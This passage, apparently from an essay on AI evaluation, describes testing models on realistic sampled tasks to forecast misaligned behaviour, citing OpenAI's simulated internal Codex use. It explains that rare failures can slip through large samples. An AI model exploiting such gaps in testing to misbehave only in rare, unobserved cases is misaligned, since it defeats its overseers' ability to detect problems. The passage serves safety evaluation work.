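Developers can reduce this problem by testing models on realistic work. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI tries to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating internal use of its coding tool, Codex. Tasks sampled from real use are closer than artificial tests to the situations that matter, as long as people keep using the model in similar ways. But rare failures are still hard to find. If a model has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each task, a sample of 10,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no failures.
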